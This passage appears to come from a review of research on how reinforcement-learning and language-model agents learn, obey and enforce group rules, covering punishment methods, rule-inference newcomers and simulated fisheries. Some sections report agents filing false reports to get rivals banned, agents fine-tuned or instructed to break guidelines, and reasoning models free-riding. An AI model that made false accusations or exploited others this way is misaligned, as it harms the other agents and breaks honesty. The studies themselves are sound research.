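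The experiments therefore test two other claims: that reliable fines teach offenders to comply, and that agents can work out what to fine without being given a rule. Testing whether the policing could survive self-interest would require letting one agent choose to stop issuing fines. If it earned more than the rest by doing so, second-order free-riding would still be a problem.

### How the methods compare in Foraging

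Groups using APC earned a collective return of 439.3 points in Foraging, averaged over five training runs, before subtracting fines and punishment costs. Tang and colleagues gave the first four methods below a punishing action, and the other three have their own ways of punishing.

| Method | What it adds | Result in Foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Independent actor-critic | Nothing | Special agents kept taking forbidden berries |
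| LOLA | Takes other agents' learning into account | Same |
| Social influence | Rewards agents for affecting what others do | Same |
| D3C | Lets agents learn to share rewards | Lower return than independent actor-critic |
| Separate punishment network | Chooses whom to punish, and trains on the group's total reward from the game | Special agents kept taking forbidden berries |
| Classifier Norm Model | Gives a pseudo-reward for punishing with the group | Same |
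| LPOLA | Rewards agents for penalising an action they predicted | Lower return than independent actor-critic |

The results for the first three methods fit the earlier arithmetic, in which ordinary training does not credit an enforcer for the benefits of deterrence. But these agents also had a harder task, because they had to learn when to punish and lost foraging time if punishing used up a turn. APC agents punish while they forage, and several can fine the same offender at once, which is necessary to deter a special agent.

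The failure of the separate punishment network is more puzzling. Tang and colleagues say that it and the policy network both maximise the group's total reward from the game, so a special agent trained this way should have a reason to leave forbidden berries alone even if nobody punishes it. Agents with this network also kept taking each other's coins in the Coin Game, where a player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained on the group's total reward did better in the same game than agents using their own method. The version with a punishment network may therefore have been poorly trained, which would make it a weak comparison.

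*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) lets each agent decide how to divide its own reward among the group, rather than relying on punishment. An agent starts by keeping everything, tries a small random change for a while, and moves in the opposite direction if it does worse. In principle this could protect the berries. If common agents gave a special agent 5% of their rewards and had 50 berries still to eat, the special agent would lose $0.05 \times 2 \times 50 = 5$ points from a forbidden harvest, more than the 4 it gains. But a common agent has to find a useful division among twelve agents by trial and error, which may be why the method did badly here after doing well with fewer agents.

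### What each part contributes

Tang and colleagues also trained two reduced versions of APC. In one, a randomly initialised network replaced the trained predictor. In the other, the punishment probability stayed at 1. The figures again leave out fines and punishment costs:

| Game | Full method | Untrained predictor | Probability fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |
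| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |

The comparison makes the predictor look more important than it is. Every harvest in Foraging is worth between 1 and 4 points, so groups with the full method must have harvested at least 110 berries on average, while groups with the untrained predictor harvested at most about 60. Spoiled berries alone cannot account for this gap, so the groups with the untrained predictor must also have foraged much less.

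Misdirected punishment is the likely cause. An untrained network tends to give all actions similar probabilities, which puts some of them just above the threshold, and the formula then fines these at nearly full strength. The stag hunt results also suggest this. Each of the four agents can earn 1 point by hunting a hare alone, so even a completely selfish group could earn 4, but these groups earned almost nothing. The 60.6 in Foraging therefore reflects how much damage arbitrary fines can do. Comparing the results with those of independent learners would better measure what the trained predictor adds, but Tang and colleagues report those results only as learning curves.

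The adaptive probability raised the Foraging score by only about half a point, or 0.1%, which is less than one full-strength punishment takes from the two agents involved. Tang and colleagues explain that offenders in these groups soon learn to comply, so there is little to punish whatever the probability. The adaptive probability is meant to reduce the points lost to punishment, but the Foraging score excludes those losses and so could not show a reduction.

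Adjusting the probability of punishment has a visible effect only against opponents that do not respond to fines. In the public goods game and the stag hunt, Tang and colleagues placed an APC agent with opponents that always defected, always cooperated or acted at random. The agent spared the cooperators. It punished the other two often at first, then less as the fines failed to change their behavior. With the probability fixed at 1, it kept punishing them. Tang and colleagues did not run this test in Foraging, where no longer punishing a special agent would save the enforcers points but leave the berries unprotected.

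APC did well in the other games too. In Snowdrift, four agents can clear six piles of snow. Each cleared pile earns every agent 6 points, and the agent that clears it loses 4, so the maximum total is 120. In the stag hunt, at least two agents have to hunt a stag together, and two stags worth 10 points each give a maximum of 20. In the Coin Game, where Tang and colleagues' version of the Classifier Norm Model failed, two players that take every coin they can reach would total about zero.

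### Paying enforcers out of the fine

LPOLA, one of the two methods that did worse than independent learning in Foraging, comes from *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), an earlier attempt to solve the free-rider problem directly by giving the fine to the enforcer. Agents meet in random pairs, and each chooses its own action and names one it wants to penalise. If the partner takes the named action, the partner loses the fine and the agent that named the action receives it. This transfer leaves the group's total reward unchanged and gives enforcers an immediate reason to punish.

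In the prisoner's dilemma with a fine of 2 points, independent learners reached full cooperation after about 500 steps. In public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, more than 90% cooperated when fines were possible, while cooperation without fines stayed low and unstable. In a test with 16 agents, those able to penalise others earned more late in training than those that could not, whatever the mix of the two. Schmid and colleagues say that each contribution was 1 point, but they plot total rewards for 64 agents on a scale that runs to 3,500. Contributions of 1 could yield at most 64, so it is unclear how large the fines were relative to the gain from defecting.

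The weakness is that an agent earns the fine for predicting its partner correctly, even if the partner has done nothing wrong. Early in training most agents defect, so predicting defection is profitable, and this drives the group towards cooperation. Once most agents cooperate, the incentive reverses. In groups of 64 with a fine of 160, about 60 agents ended up cooperating and 4 defecting, so an agent could expect about 10 points per step from predicting defection and about 150 from predicting cooperation.

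About 14 agents, including the 4 defectors, penalised cooperation, but the other 50 kept naming defection as the act to penalise. Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium in the two-player version and suggest that cooperation lasts there because agents gradually stop exploring. In the larger groups, less exploration may also have kept most agents from discovering that they could earn more by punishing cooperators.

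This incentive could also explain the poor result in Foraging. Picking common berries is easy to predict, so an agent rewarded for correct predictions has a reason to penalise it. Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to pseudo-rewards that drew agents away from the game. They call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that punishing directly rewards the enforcer. In the original design, though, the enforcer's reward is taken from the offender's rather than added by the designers.

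### Boycotting offenders

Agents can also punish without any fine, by taking the food an offender wants. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built this into the reward of agents that already comply. A detector labels the offenders, and each compliant agent then learns from

$$R'_i = R_i - B \times (\text{average reward of the detected offenders}),$$

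where $B$ is the boycotting ratio. This works like envy aimed only at offenders, so a careful harvester that gets ahead is safe unless the detector makes a mistake.

In the first experiment, five agents gathered apples, and a rule limited them to three at a time because a tree dies after losing more than five. Four agents obeyed, and one took up to five. In the second, the rule told agents to train on a reward that discourages taking apples in quick succession, and the offender was an agent that gathered faster than the others. Returns count the apples each agent collected:

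| Boycotting ratio | Compliant agents, first experiment | Offender, first experiment | Compliant agents, second experiment | Offender, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | 795.5 | 1,110.0 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | 791.2 | 1,045.0 |
| 1 | 949.5 | 891.7 | 777.8 | 969.0 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | 762.2 | 869.6 |
| 2 | 909.9 | 818.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 |

The offender would have earned 984.7 in the first experiment and 887.2 in the second if it had complied. A ratio of 1 was therefore enough to make offending unprofitable in the first experiment, but the stronger offender in the second required a ratio of 1.5. At those ratios, compliant agents collected about 3% and 4% fewer apples than they did without a boycott. An agent that obeyed the rule but left the boycott to others might avoid some of this loss, which is another form of second-order free-riding. Sun and colleagues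 acknowledge that a high ratio could lead agents to stop complying.

The experiments also fixed in advance which agents would comply, always at least 80% of the group, so no offender started complying along the way. The comparison shows only that a self-interested agent would have earned more by complying.

A third experiment, with eight compliant agents and two free to comply or offend, suggests that boycotts weaken as offenders become more common. With a ratio of 2, a lone offender earned 481.0, compared with 728.1 if both complied. When both offended, each earned 677.8, and one that switched to compliance would have gained only about 5 points. This may be because the formula subtracts the average reward of all offenders, so when there are two, taking an apple from one of them reduces the boycotter's loss by only half as much.

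Refusing to deal with offenders may have even less effect when nobody cooperates to begin with. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) trained pairs of agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where either agent could break off contact, leaving both with 0 points for that round. They programmed one agent to stay connected to a cooperator and cut off a defector, but this alone did not produce cooperation. Mutual defection also earned 0 points, so a defector lost nothing by being cut off unless its partner would otherwise have cooperated.

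## Newcomers that must work out what is forbidden

Agents using Tang and colleagues' method judge others by how much those others harm them. This doesn't help a newcomer to a group whose rule protects someone else or, like the taboo on harmless berries, protects nobody. The newcomer has to discover such a rule before it can enforce it. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers learn rules from a public record of punishments, but a newcomer can also learn from what others avoid.

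### Learning from the apples that others leave

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume most others pursue their own interests while following a shared set of rules. If an agent passes up food it could easily have eaten, a rule may be the reason.

The game combines an orchard with a river that agents have to keep clean. Colours show which land belongs to which agent, and each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The learner considers 68 candidate rules. Of these, 31 are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's land, and 37 are obligations, such as requiring agents that look like cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. Each rule starts with a probability of 5%. The learner updates each rule's probability separately after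 every action it sees, and obeys a rule once its probability reaches 95%.

Suppose the learner sees an experienced agent standing next to an apple on someone else's land. An apple is worth 1 point, any action costs 0.01, and breaking a known rule costs 1 point of pseudo-reward. The learner assumes that others choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the value of the action to them. To keep the example simple, the agent can only take the apple or walk away, and only immediate reward counts:

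- If there is no rule, taking the apple is worth 0.99 and walking away −0.01, so the agent walks away with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$.
- If there is a rule, taking the apple is also worth −0.01, so the agent walks away with probability 0.50.

The agent walks away. The learner's new probability for the rule is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.50}{0.05 \times 0.50 + 0.95 \times 0.27} \approx 0.089.$$

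One untouched apple thus raises the probability from 5% to about 9%, and ten in a row would raise it above 95%. If the agent had taken the apple instead, the probability would have fallen only from 5% to about 3.5%, because the learner expects some violations. In this simplified version, belief in the rule grows over time as long as agents leave the apple more than 38% of the time, so they could take most of the apples and still convince the learner that taking them is forbidden.

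### What the learner got right and wrong

In the first experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions. It had trouble with the rule that farmers must pay cleaners in apples, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. The learner therefore tended to conclude that no such rule existed, and its average confidence in the rule was only 0.4 at the end.

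By then, the learner had accepted 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. With five real rules, it had accepted roughly 13 in total, about nine of them false. Some false rules did no harm because they overlapped with real ones. Others came from coincidence. For example, the river was cleaned regularly, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was more than 55% dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden then.

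A false rule may only make an agent that obeys it a little too cautious, but an agent that enforces it would punish innocent agents. Under the rule about the dirty river, for example, an enforcer would punish a cleaner for walking to the river to clean it.

Following the five rules helped the group. The collective return kept rising during the episode, and few apple fields dried out. The return includes no fines because nobody punishes. When the experienced agents followed no rules, fields dried out quickly. The duty to clean the river made a large difference, while bans on picking apples in sparse areas had little effect.

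Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether rules survive when newcomers gradually replace older agents. In groups of six, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations sometimes disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because newcomers could learn a role's duties only from the other agent in that role. In another experiment, three learners with no established rules to copy still came to agree on some. Many of these rules were pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing east, which appears to have emerged in six of 13 runs.

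None of these agents punishes anyone. They obey because the designers gave them a built-in penalty for breaking rules they believe are in force. The 68 candidate rules include one to punish violators, but the experienced agents followed five others. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that punishment is missing and suggest adding it as an action, a learned behaviour or a rule of its own. They note that punishment would provide evidence of a rule as well as a motive to obey it.

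A punishment could be strong evidence that a rule exists. If agents punish 60% of the offences they see but only 2% of harmless acts, seeing one punishment would raise a newcomer's estimate of the probability of a rule from 5% to 61%. Seeing one apple left untouched would raise it far less.

### Fifty arbitrary rules

*NormGym* places a newcomer in a café with five to nine scripted agents. Any agent that breaks the hidden rule gets a red X that everyone can see for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation and earns 10 for each errand it completes. The environment issues these punishments automatically, so no agent has to decide whether to punish.

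The 50 rules fall into four families:

- Access (12 rules) governs where agents may go, such as which door they may leave by.
- Procedure (11 rules) governs how or when an agent may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16 rules) governs how agents queue, such as in a zigzag to the left.
- Allocation (11 rules) governs who may use what, such as which seats are for agents in orange shirts.

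The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, and one of the scripted agents ignores it so that there are violations to observe. After that, the newcomer can no longer change its stated version of the rule. It then plays three test episodes in the café and three in a place it has not seen, such as a bank or a library. Success means completing both errands without a violation, so the newcomer cannot take the shortest route, which always breaks the rule.

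| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Deep Q-learning, better of two networks | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| People, best result for each of 25 rules | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Four smaller language models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. Claude Opus 5 usually finished its errands, so most of its failures came from breaking the rule. The small drop in new places suggests that it had learned something more general than a route through the café. It did worst on the allocation family, at 30.3%, which was also the hardest for people.

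The human figure overstates how well an average person would do. Fifty people tried two rules each, an average of four people per rule, and the figure uses only the best result for each rule. It shows that the rules are learnable, which was its purpose.

The deep Q-learning agents had a million steps to learn each rule. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one of the two networks completed every errand in the café but followed the rule in only 6.7% of episodes. With the penalties, it followed the rule in 8.0% of episodes and mostly stopped completing errands. It had learned to avoid violations by doing very little, and it waited on 55% of its steps.

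### Why an enforcer has to learn from other agents' punishments

The language models' stated rules improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others punished and hardly at all after they saw others comply. For more than 50 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol maintained that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without punishment, but dropped the rule only after it was punished for one of its own moves. By contrast, most people reported learning from watching others, or equally from others' behaviour and their own violations.

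Part of this gap may come from how the models receive the evidence. According to the appendix to *NormGym*, a model's prompt and memory describe its own punishments in words, while other agents' punishments appear as red crosses in the image. Presenting both in the same form would make the test fairer.

If the weakness is real, it would be a particular problem for enforcers. A newcomer that learns only from its own punishments has to break a rule before it can learn it, and in Foraging one forbidden harvest is enough to ruin the common berries. Its own punishments may also teach it nothing about the rules for other agents. For example, if agents in orange have to leave by the left door and agents in green by the bottom door, a newcomer in orange could learn its own door by trial and error and still not know whether an agent in green is breaking the rule.

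The test also barely penalises false rules that don't stop the newcomer from completing its errands. In Claude Opus 5's final answers, 43% of the separate rules were additions with no basis in the real rule. In one case it described the correct queue but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. A newcomer can follow all of these and still pass. But if it punished others for breaking them, much of its punishment would be misdirected.

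Wynn and colleagues found a similar problem when a newcomer joined a written debate. The group followed one of 48 arbitrary rules, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", and refused to share its reasoning with anyone who broke it. When individual members also had unrelated habits, such as using a particular symbol, newcomers copied these along with the rule. The better they followed the rule, the more they tended to copy the habits. They did so even when the habits included writing a sonnet before answering and replies were limited to 200 words. An enforcer that made this mistake would punish agents for not sharing another member's unrelated habit.

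GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a similar check in *NormGym*. When all the scripted agents shared an irrelevant habit, it still succeeded in every episode for six of eight rules. But the check used only rules the model had already learned perfectly, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on harder ones.

### What fine-tuning changed

*NormGym* also tried to train the skill directly, fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 rules and testing it on the other 17. One form of training rewarded the model for choosing permitted moves, another for judging whether another agent's move broke the rule, and a third for both. The combined training worked best, raising success in the full test from 0% to 13.7%. Training on judgment alone left it at 0%.

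The judgment exercise is the closest to an enforcer's job. Training on it raised accuracy from 53.4% to 79.9%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the combined training reached 83.6%. Half of the moves in this exercise were violations, but far fewer would be in a mostly obedient group. If 5% of moves broke the rule and the model judged both violations and permitted moves correctly 80% of the time, only about one in six of its accusations would be correct. In the poisonous-berry game of Köster and colleagues, an enforcer punishing at that accuracy would lose points even with the bounty.

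Fine-tuning also failed to fix the models' main weakness. In the full test, their stated rules still barely changed after they saw others punished.

### Knowing a rule and choosing to enforce it

An agent that infers a rule and obeys it may still be unwilling to enforce it. In their research agenda for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and colleagues argue that if a group can get its members to punish, compliance follows, because people avoid what others punish. Getting members to comply does not ensure that they will punish. Newcomers in *NormGym* cannot punish, so even a perfect score would not show whether they would give up reward to do so. Testing that would require an option to punish in which the punisher loses reward and receives no bounty.

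People often recognise a violation and let it pass. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would react to 17 short scenes, such as someone swearing at a children's daycare. Participants chose to do nothing 73% of the time. Otherwise they said they would gossip about the person, avoid them or make a derogatory remark.

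They then saw how earlier participants had reacted to 22 different scenes. The researchers had selected these reactions so that 15 of the 22 showed the same kind of punishment. Finally, participants responded to the original 17 scenes again. A statistical model estimated how likely they were to choose the punishment they had mostly seen:

| Punishment mostly seen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 2.55% | 5.97% |
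| Avoiding the person | 1.24% | 2.66% |
| Derogatory remark | 1.00% | 1.64% |

The changes were small, but they carried over to scenes in which participants had not seen anyone else react. The evidence is clearest for gossip, which rose by only about 1 percentage point among participants who had mostly seen another punishment. For each of the other two punishments, the increase was significantly larger than in one of the two comparison groups but not the other. Participants shifted slightly in how they would respond to an offence, but their ratings of how inappropriate the scenes were did not change overall.

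Every group saw others' reactions, so part of the general rise in punishment could come from answering the same questions twice. Participants only said what they would do, and never had to confront anyone or risk retaliation. The sample was 93% women and almost entirely white.

Language models seem to predict more punishment than people do. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 871 people on 450 everyday violations. People answered that the observer would or should do nothing 60% of the time when the observer was a stranger, and 22% of the time when the observer was a close friend or family member. The models tended to predict gossip or confrontation where people expected the observer to do nothing. A newcomer that relied on such predictions might punish offences that the group normally tolerates.

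Willingness to punish is not enough either, as *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) illustrates. When language models could punish one another in a game about contributing to a group, they often chose the wrong targets, though a model with 32 billion parameters tended to punish those who contributed little. The option to punish did not increase cooperation at any model size tested.

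## Language-model agents policing a shared fishery

Unlike the newcomers in *NormGym*, language-model agents in a family of simulated fisheries read the rule in their instructions and can act against offenders almost from the start, without having to discover punishment by trial and error. The main difficulty is instead getting them to punish the right agents.

These fisheries are based on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its agents share a lake, choose a catch each round and talk to one another. If they take too many fish, the stock collapses. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that smaller models often exhausted the fish, and that agents in GovSim could not give up reward to punish each other. Later versions add various forms of enforcement.

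### The lake and its rule

The most direct test of policing is *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, which Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt published in July 2026. Their lake starts full, with 3,000 fish, and between 4 and 20 agents can each take up to 100 per round. If $P$ fish are left after the catch, the next round starts with

$$P + 0.3P\left(1 - \frac{P}{3000}\right)$$

fish. If fewer than 100 are left, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more.

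Regrowth peaks at 225 fish per round, when 1,500 are left after the catch. Twenty agents can therefore take about 11 fish each per round indefinitely. If all 20 take the maximum of 100, the lake collapses on their second catch. If only four agents fished and always took the maximum, it would collapse on their thirteenth catch, before the 15-round game ended.

The forbidden resource is any fish beyond what the lake can replace, but the rule sets no numerical limit. It is adapted from a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries and asks agents to fish sustainably, to be cautious when the effects are unclear and to be honest about their catches. Agents see the size of the stock and everyone's last catch, but they have to judge how large a catch breaks the rule.

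### What changes when the rule comes in words

An enforcer in the poisonous-berry game had to combine elementary moves to chase and zap its target. Agents in the fishery learn from their instructions that they have a report action, that every agent is responsible for reporting violations, and that a report may get its target banned. They do no further training during the game, but they can see their five most recent rounds.

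Reporting carries no penalty for the reporter, and an agent can file a report in the same turn as its catch, so it saves nothing by leaving the reporting to others. A banned agent takes no more fish, which leaves more for the rest, so the reporter benefits within the same game. Second-order free-riding, the main obstacle in Foraging, therefore hardly arises. But an agent can also gain by getting an innocent rival banned.

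### Accurate and false reports

Ye and Steinhardt built groups in which half the agents were meant to follow the guidelines and half were meant to break them. To create the norm-breaking agents, they fine-tuned some on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to fishing, and instructed others to win at all costs. Stronger versions of that instruction also encouraged agents to misuse reports. Each game ran for 15 rounds, with eight random seeds. At first, any report removed its target immediately, without a check.

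Another language model judged afterwards who had broken the guidelines. A report counted as accurate if that model had flagged the reported agent, and as false otherwise.

The fine-tuned agents broke the guidelines much more often than the compliant ones, but their reports in the fishery were mostly accurate. Offenders disappeared faster than compliant agents, as intended. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a different base model.

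Agents instructed to win filed false reports at far higher rates, even when their instructions did not mention reporting. These reports eliminated most of the group within three rounds, before fishing could have much effect on the lake.

Some reports that counted as false may have been justified. Ye and Steinhardt compared the judge with a more expensive one on 480 agents from the fishery. The second judge found violations by 81 (37%) of the 218 agents that the first had cleared. The first judge also read each agent's private reasoning, so it could flag an offence that no other agent could have noticed.

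### Why reports were more accurate in the fishery

The same fine-tuned models behaved differently in two other environments. In one, marketing agents competed for the votes of simulated users. In the other, chatbots competed in pairs to give the preferred answer. In both, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports, and compliant agents disappeared nearly as fast as offenders.

Ye and Steinhardt explain the difference by what an agent gains when another agent is banned. A marketing agent benefits from the ban of any competitor, even one that follows the rules, while a fisher benefits most when the ban removes the agents that take the most fish.

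If 12 fishers share the lake's maximum regrowth of 225 fish equally, each takes 18.75 per round. Banning one of them lets the other 11 take about 20.5 each, a gain of 1.7. If the banned agent had instead been taking 100 fish, the others could have taken only about 11.4 each without shrinking the stock, so the ban gains them about 9 each. The others therefore benefit even from a false report, but they gain about five times as much from an accurate one.

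Fishers also have better evidence, because they see every catch, while a marketing agent sees only the most popular posts. A high rate of offending could make careless reports look accurate, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because the judge flagged about 55% of agents in the fishery and 56% in the chatbot game, where false reports were common.

The agents instructed to win had the same reasons to report accurately as the fine-tuned agents, yet they reported indiscriminately. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the instructions. However, the two groups also used different versions of the model. The fine-tuned agents started from a version that answers directly, and the instructed agents from one that reasons at length first, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions.

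### Weighing reports by the reporter's record

Ye and Steinhardt tried four ways to make the system harder to misuse. The simplest has a small language model check the reported agent's recent actions before any ban. Agents lose nothing when the check rejects a false report, so they can file another in the next round. A harsher version bans the reporter if the check rejects its report. This deters false reports but also removes compliant agents that file a mistaken one.

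The other two mechanisms give each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. If the check has confirmed $v$ of them and rejected $f$, the plain score is

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f}.$$

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and a check takes place only when that total reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to start a check. If the check confirms the offence, the target is out of the game. Either way, every agent that contributed to the total gets an updated score, and the total returns to zero.

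With the plain score, two accurate reports make up for each false one. The escalating score makes each false report count more than the last:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}.$$

The table follows an agent that files one accurate report and then two false ones:

| Checked reports so far | Plain score | Escalating score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One accurate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
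| One accurate, one false | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| One accurate, two false | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Under the escalating formula, an agent needs five accurate reports to return to its starting score after its first false report. After the second, it needs 17. In 100 checked reports, an agent could file 33 false ones and still keep its starting score under the plain formula, but only five under the escalating one.

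The score limits how often an unreliable agent can start a check, but it does not prevent it from starting one. The target's total builds up until a check takes place, so even an agent with a score of 0.23 could start one by reporting the same target three times. An honest agent's score also falls whenever the small checking model wrongly rejects its report, which is a risk with guidelines this vague.

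### How well the mechanisms worked

Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of offenders removed against the share of compliant agents removed, and compared the result with removing agents at random. Random removal scores 1. If both shares rise steadily, a score of 2 means that the mechanism removes offenders at twice the rate of compliant agents. These are the scores for the fishery:

| Mechanism | Fine-tuned agents | Instructed to win | Encouraged to misuse reports | Told directly to misuse reports |
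|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every report removes its target | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Check each report | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Check, and ban false reporters | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| Plain reliability score | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Escalating reliability score | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

Without checks, the system was slightly worse than random removal against all three kinds of instructed agent. Checks alone helped little. The escalating score worked best against agents instructed only to win and came second in every other column. Its results were the most consistent across the three environments. Ye and Steinhardt report that when their best mechanism and the unchecked system had removed the same share of offenders, their mechanism had removed half as large a share of compliant agents.

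The plain score did better with fine-tuned agents. When most reports are accurate, heavy penalties may mainly reduce the influence of agents that make occasional mistakes. But the scores are noisy. In a smaller test with four seeds, raising the penalty factor from 3 to 5 doubled the escalating score's result in this column to 8.93, but raising the factor to 7 lowered the result to 5.33. Ye and Steinhardt attribute such isolated peaks to chance.

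Reliability scores can also reduce checking, because reports from unreliable agents lead to a check less often. They did so in most conditions in the other two environments, but in the fishery, the escalating score needed 6% to 40% more checking than the simple check in three of the four conditions.

These results show whom each mechanism removes but not how many fish survive. Every ban removes a harvester, so even a group that banned innocent agents could end up with a healthy lake, much as zapping let the orchard in Perolat and colleagues' study recover.

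Many violations may also go unreported. Ye and Steinhardt suggest small rewards for confirmed reports, or mandatory reviews of randomly chosen agents, but warn that each could create new opportunities for misuse.

### Punishment that can lower the enforcer's score

Agents in Ye and Steinhardt's fishery don't lose reward by reporting. Other experiments test whether language-model agents will give up reward to punish. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, designed a lake where agents can do this. Ten villagers choose how much effort to put into fishing. Each has to eat a fixed amount of fish every round and dies if its payoff falls below zero. Villagers can punish one another, learn from more successful neighbours and vote on a shared rule.

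In GovSim, agents cooperated more when the prompt explained that the lake would end up empty if everyone took more than a certain amount. Gupta and colleagues leave out such explanations, so their agents have to infer the consequences from what happens.

Gupta and colleagues first tested simple programmed agents. Each sometimes inspected another agent at random and could punish it if its catch exceeded the group's limit. When punishment was switched off after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed sooner and the fish ran out faster. This is good evidence that punishment protected the lake, but it does not show that agents would choose to punish at a loss to themselves, because the program fixed how they punished and the parameter table lists the punishment cost as zero.

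The "selfish" programmed agents put more effort into fishing than the "altruistic" ones, but that table shows that they also punished violations 40–50% of the time, compared with at most 10% for the altruistic agents. Differences between the groups could therefore come from heavier fishing, more frequent punishment or both.

The experiments with language-model agents varied voting and social learning rather than punishment. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 across all conditions. Voting alone helped most when agents started with selfish advice, and these groups lasted 38.2 rounds. One group of DeepSeek-R1 agents eventually came up with its own enforcement rule, a strict range of fishing effort "with penalties", but the experiments do not show how much punishment contributed to the agents' survival.

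### How the size of the fine affects cooperation

The restaurant experiment of Warnakulasuriya and colleagues gives some evidence about the size of fines. Some agents ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them. When the instructions left the language model to decide how much a punishment took from the enforcer and the offender, this strategy took over both populations. When each punishment took 1 point from the enforcer and 3 or 6 from the offender, the strategy dwindled or disappeared in all four runs.

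A formula rather than the language model decided how strategies spread. An agent with payoff $\pi_A$ compared itself with a randomly chosen agent with payoff $\pi_B$ and adopted its strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_B - \pi_A)}}.$$

An enforcer that had lost 1 point by punishing but was otherwise level with a non-punisher would switch to the non-punisher's strategy 73% of the time. An offender 3 points behind would switch to a more successful strategy 95% of the time. Large fines therefore spread compliance quickly, but even a small loss from punishing gives non-punishers an advantage. Each condition was run only once, so chance could account for some of the differences.

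### Free-riding by reasoning models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether agents would choose to give up reward for enforcement. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each copy joined a group with or without sanctions and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within the group. If all seven joined the same group, a contributor got back about 0.23 tokens for each one it put in.

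In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another agent or to give it 1. The table compares several models with people who had played a similar game in an earlier experiment:

| Players | Average contribution | Share contributing 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near zero by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
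| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 0.88 |

The four reasoning models, listed last in the table, contributed less than the others. o1-mini's explanations included the argument that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff when nobody could punish it. But o3-mini at the medium setting always joined the group with sanctions and contributed about half its tokens, so reasoning did not always lead to free-riding. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at the high setting each come from a single run, and all the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

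People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. One possible advantage of rewards is that they leave the group's total unchanged, since one agent gains the token that another spends, whereas a punishment removes 4 tokens in all. But agents can also reward each other without contributing anything, so preferring rewards does not necessarily protect the common pool.

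### Fishers trained on a shared reward

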